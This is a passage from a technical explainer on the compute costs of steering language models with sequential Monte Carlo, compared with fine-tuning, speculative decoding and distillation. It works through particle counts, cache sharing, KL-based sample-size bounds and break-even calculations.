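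They take these results to mean that safety training works partly as a thin layer near the output, which determines whether detecting a harmful request changes the model's response. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and were safety-trained with supervised examples or DPO, so the dispositions of larger models trained with reinforcement learning might be harder to dislodge. Steering a safety-trained model preserves whatever safety disposition it has, provided the potential does not select against that disposition.

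## What each approach costs

Steering a fixed model with sequential Monte Carlo avoids the cost of training but makes each answer more expensive to generate. The added cost depends on the number of particles, the scorer, the hardware and how far the target is from what the base model would normally write.

### The bill for one answer

A sampler with N particles generates up to N answers to return one. Azizi and colleagues count N × T token evaluations for an answer of T tokens.

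Scoring partial answers adds to the computation needed to generate them. A parser adds little, but a learned scorer can require more computation than generation. Puri and colleagues steered a 1-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so scoring a token took about seven times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the scorer also reprocesses the partial answer from the beginning after each of ten equal steps, it processes 55 steps of text (1 + 2 + … + 10) instead of 10. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that hosting and running a reward model often adds high latency.

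Users also wait longer to see any text. An ordinary chatbot can display tokens as it generates them, but an SMC sampler may later discard any partial answer, so the program normally shows nothing until the slowest particle has finished. At 50 tokens per second, an ordinary 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the user can start reading at once. If the longest of ten particles runs to 900 tokens, the user waits 18 seconds to see any text, even if the program returns a particle that ended after 300.

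The program could still display part of the answer early, once all the particles begin with the same words, because the final answer must then begin with those words too (unless the sampler uses rejuvenation). But if every particle later broke a hard rule, the program would have to withdraw text that the user had already read.

### What sharing and batching save

Puri and colleagues note that particles with the same opening can share its cached data, so total generation takes no more computation than writing N complete answers. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) duplicate a particle by copying pointers to its stored data instead of the data itself. With eight particles, sharing reduced the cache's size by 72.3%.

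Azizi and colleagues found that only about 14 of 64 particles typically had descendants after resampling. Their program keeps one cache for each surviving particle and copies it only when that particle's descendants start to differ. On MATH500, peak memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over prompts, was 18.4 GB with 64 particles, compared with 15.5 GB for a single answer. Very long texts or many more particles could still exceed the memory of one graphics card.

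Batching particles saves time because a GPU generating text for one user spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use each read for many particles. Azizi and colleagues timed the sampler with 64 particles on four models and four benchmarks. It took between 0.76 and 3.14 times as long as generating one ordinary answer. It was faster in some cases, probably because its answers were shorter.

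Metropolis–Hastings sampling from the same target took 10 to 43 times as long as an ordinary answer. It is slower than SMC because its rewrites run one after another, while SMC generates its particles in parallel. The total number of tokens doesn't explain the difference. With an answer of 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, Metropolis–Hastings generates about 43 answers' worth of tokens, slightly less than SMC with 48 particles.

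These timings understate how much SMC slows a busy server. In one of Emara and colleagues' calculations, a card can process about 295 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the bottleneck. One user with ten particles is far below that limit, so the extra particles add almost no time. Thirty such users reach it, and each further particle then slows other customers' requests. A large provider that already batches its customers' requests would therefore need about as much computing time as for N separate answers, while a person running a model on an otherwise idle machine would need much less.

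### Whether the checks are cheap

Loula and colleagues describe the overhead of their method as minimal. They found the cost of resampling negligible and measured the expensive potentials separately:

| Task | Added time per token |
|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.3 ms |
| Data science | 7 ms |
| Planning goals | 11 ms |
| SQL | 31 ms |

The checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Many of them need to run only at the end of a statement or clause, and they use ordinary processors, which are cheaper to rent than graphics cards.

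The 30-millisecond SQL check could take longer than generating a token, though, since the card in that experiment needs roughly 10 milliseconds to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model once. Over a 100-token query, the check adds about three seconds. It also gave the smallest improvement of all the checks for the time it took. Adding it to grammar-only SMC raised accuracy by only 0.02, whereas the molecule check took a hundredth of the time and raised the score by 0.37.

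Small steered models that beat larger ones don't necessarily use less computation, because each particle adds to the total. On data science, ten particles from an 8-billion-parameter model outscored one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the two used about the same arithmetic per token, since ten times 8 is 80. The smaller model's main advantage is that its weights need about a ninth of the memory.

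### Why distance from the target is expensive

All these costs grow with N, and the N that a sampler needs depends on how far its proposal is from the target. For plain importance sampling, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the necessary number of samples is roughly

exp( KL(σ ‖ q) )

where σ is the target and q the proposal. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Five nats require about 150 samples, ten about 22,000 and twenty about 485 million.

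When the KL divergence of the target from the proposal is ten nats, a typical target answer is about 22,000 times less probable under the proposal than under the target. A sampler that draws far fewer answers than that will probably miss most of the target's probability mass and underestimate Z.

The simplest case is a hard constraint with the base model as the proposal. If the base model's answers satisfy the constraint with probability Z, each valid answer is 1/Z times more probable under the target, so the divergence is log(1/Z) and the formula gives 1/Z samples. If one answer in 10,000 satisfies the constraint, the divergence is 9.2 nats and the sampler needs about 10,000 samples, the same as rejection sampling.

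The formula gives only a rough estimate of how many samples are needed. With exactly 10,000 draws, the chance of finding at least one valid answer is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. The theorem also gives a sharp threshold only if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. A calculation based on the variance of the weights can give a far larger sample count. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes this to a few rare but enormous weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence after taking logarithms.

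The problem is worse for long answers because divergence adds up over tokens. If steering changes each next-token distribution by an average of 0.05 nats, the total is five nats after 100 tokens and ten after 200. Going from 100 to 200 tokens therefore multiplies the required sample size by about 150.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that a user can either draw more samples or reduce the divergence by approaching the target in stages. SMC does the latter. With ten stages of one nat each, the threshold is about three samples per stage, so a few dozen particles might replace 22,000 independent answers. This works only if the scores of partial answers are informative. Otherwise, the last step has to cover all ten nats, and the number of samples needed is exponential again. The theorems on twist accuracy give conditions under which the computation needed grows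 only polynomially with length.

If fine-tuning brings a model close to σ, each answer then takes only one generation, however far σ is from the original model. But the scarcity of good answers is also a problem during reinforcement learning, because training can reward a good answer only after the model has written one.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that fine-tuning takes as much compute as generating a million ordinary answers, and that steering uses ten particles and a scorer that needs almost no compute. Each steered answer then takes as much compute as ten ordinary answers, while an answer from the fine-tuned model takes as much as one. Steering uses less compute in total for up to 1,000,000/9, or about 111,000, answers. If scoring doubles the compute for each particle, the difference per answer rises from 9 ordinary answers to 19, and the break-even point falls to about 53,000.

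More generally, the break-even number of answers is

(F − W) / (N · s − 1)

F is the cost of fine-tuning and W the cost of training a twist, both measured in ordinary answers. The factor s is 1 if scoring is free and 2 if it doubles the cost. The result is sensitive to every term:

| Change to the first case | Steering is cheaper up to |
|---|---|
| None | 111,000 answers |
| Scoring doubles the cost | 53,000 |
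| 4 particles | 333,000 |
| 64 particles | 16,000 |
| Batching cuts the cost of ten particles to that of three answers | 500,000 |
| Training a twist costs 200,000 answers | 89,000 |
| The fine-tuned model also generates four answers and keeps the best | 167,000 |

If training the twist takes as much compute as fine-tuning, steering never uses less compute overall. But a good twist can reduce the number of particles, N. If training the twist takes as much compute as generating 200,000 answers, and it cuts N from ten to four, the break-even point moves to 267,000 answers, provided that running the twist adds little compute.

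The Tülu 3 DPO model provides a rough check on whether a million is realistic. Its training data contained 271,000 preference pairs, or 542,000 answers. Updating a model on an answer takes about three times the arithmetic of one pass through the text, and DPO needs a further pass through the unchanged model. One run through the data therefore takes as much arithmetic as about 2.2 million passes, so the break-even point is 240,000 steered answers. This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the preferences. It also overstates the hardware time for training, which uses graphics cards more efficiently than generation does.

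How often the rules change can matter more than any of this. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day reaches the first break-even point after 11 days. If its rules change every week and each change requires full retraining, steering adds the compute of 630,000 ordinary answers per week, while fine-tuning adds that of a million. If the rules change once a month, steering adds 2.7 million between changes, and fine-tuning needs much less compute. Steering loses its weekly advantage if each change also requires a new twist that takes more compute than 370,000 answers. It also loses that advantage if the developer can adapt the fine-tuned model with a short run equivalent to 100,000 answers, since that lowers the break-even point to 11,000 answers, about one day's use.

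Steering is clearly the better choice for a small company with a strict output format and a few thousand requests a month, while fine-tuning is much better for an assistant with millions of users and stable rules.

### SMC as a way to generate faster

SMC can also make generation faster, a use that is easy to confuse with steering. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts tokens up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected one and discards the rest. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, but the computation spent on the discarded tokens is wasted.

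Emara and colleagues replace the rejections with weights. The draft model extends each of N particles by K tokens, and the large model scores all the extensions together. Each particle's weight is then multiplied by

p(new tokens) / q(new tokens)

where p is the large model and q the draft model. The large model adds one more token to every particle, and the program resamples if the weights have become too uneven. Each round therefore adds K + 1 tokens to every particle, with nothing to discard.

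With a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 70-billion-parameter large one, the method produced 342 tokens per second on four data-centre cards. That was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding and 2.36 times as fast as an optimised version of speculative decoding. Emara and colleagues also report that its accuracy was within 3% of the large model's on tests of reasoning, instruction-following and coding.

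The two main results come from different experiments. The accuracy tests used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The new method was 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding at settings that kept accuracy within three percentage points of that baseline. Allowing a loss of up to ten points raised the maximum speedup to 3.4 times.

This method does not align the model. Its target is the large model's own distribution, so every answer has a potential of 1. If the large model gives harmful answers to 5% of some set of requests, an accurate sampler will produce harmful answers at the same rate, but generate them faster.

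The same weights could include a potential, such as the hard constraints or exponentiated reward that Emara and colleagues suggest. A small model would then generate the particles and the large one would mostly score them, which could offset some of the computation that steering requires. Power sampling is the only one of their proposed extensions that they tested.

### Training a model to imitate the sampler

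A developer who wants answers like the sampler's with less computation per answer can distil it. The developer runs the sampler on a large set of prompts, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to give similar answers in a single generation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the developer does the difficult sampling once and spreads that computation over later answers.

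Suppose the sampler writes 50,000 training answers with ten particles each, which takes as much compute as 500,000 ordinary answers. Training on them adds the equivalent of about 150,000 more. Each answer from the distilled model then saves the equivalent of nine ordinary answers, so distillation recovers the compute it used after about 72,000 answers. If a company has already served 50,000 steered answers and kept them, it only needs to recover the training compute, which takes about 17,000 answers. A company could therefore steer while its rules are still changing and distil once they settle.

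*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the output distribution of best-of-N sampling. The training objective combines both directions of the KL divergence to balance covering all the good answers against concentrating on the most likely ones. On Google's Gemma models, BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks.

One round of distillation can make a model only as good as best-of-N from the starting model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so developers sometimes repeat it. If the imitation is perfect, the effective N multiplies with each round, so three rounds of best-of-4 give best-of-64 and five give best-of-1,024. In the earlier example with good, ordinary and bad answers, three rounds would return 90% good answers and 6% bad ones, but five would return 36% good and 64% bad. With an exponential target, repeating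 the process is equivalent to dividing β by the number of rounds. With a hard constraint, further rounds leave the target unchanged, because every output that satisfies the constraint has a weight of 1, and multiplying 1 by itself gives 1.

Distillation gives up much of what made the sampler attractive:

- Like any fine-tuned model, the distilled model can break a hard rule.
- Its errors no longer shrink as particles are added. In the A/B example, a sampler with ten particles returns answers that start with A 39% of the time instead of 31%, and a perfect imitator would learn the 39%.
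- A single generation provides no effective sample size or estimate of Z.
- A new rule requires another round of training.

Distillation also removes the protection against drift, since it is a form of fine-tuning. Training on the sampler's answers might cause less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, because the base model could have generated them, but the effects on other prompts still need testing. A LoRA adapter loaded only for the prompts that the rule covers would leave all other prompts running on the original weights.

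Another option is to keep the selection step and train the model to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes this approach for best-of-N, where the model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, since only one of the N has to succeed. Each final answer still takes N generations, but this training makes better use of them.

SMC can use the distilled model as the proposal while the original base model still defines the target, and the hard check again excludes every invalid answer. If distillation has reduced the divergence from ten nats to one, the threshold for importance sampling falls from about 22,000 samples to three. The program has to keep both models available, and each answer still takes several generations.
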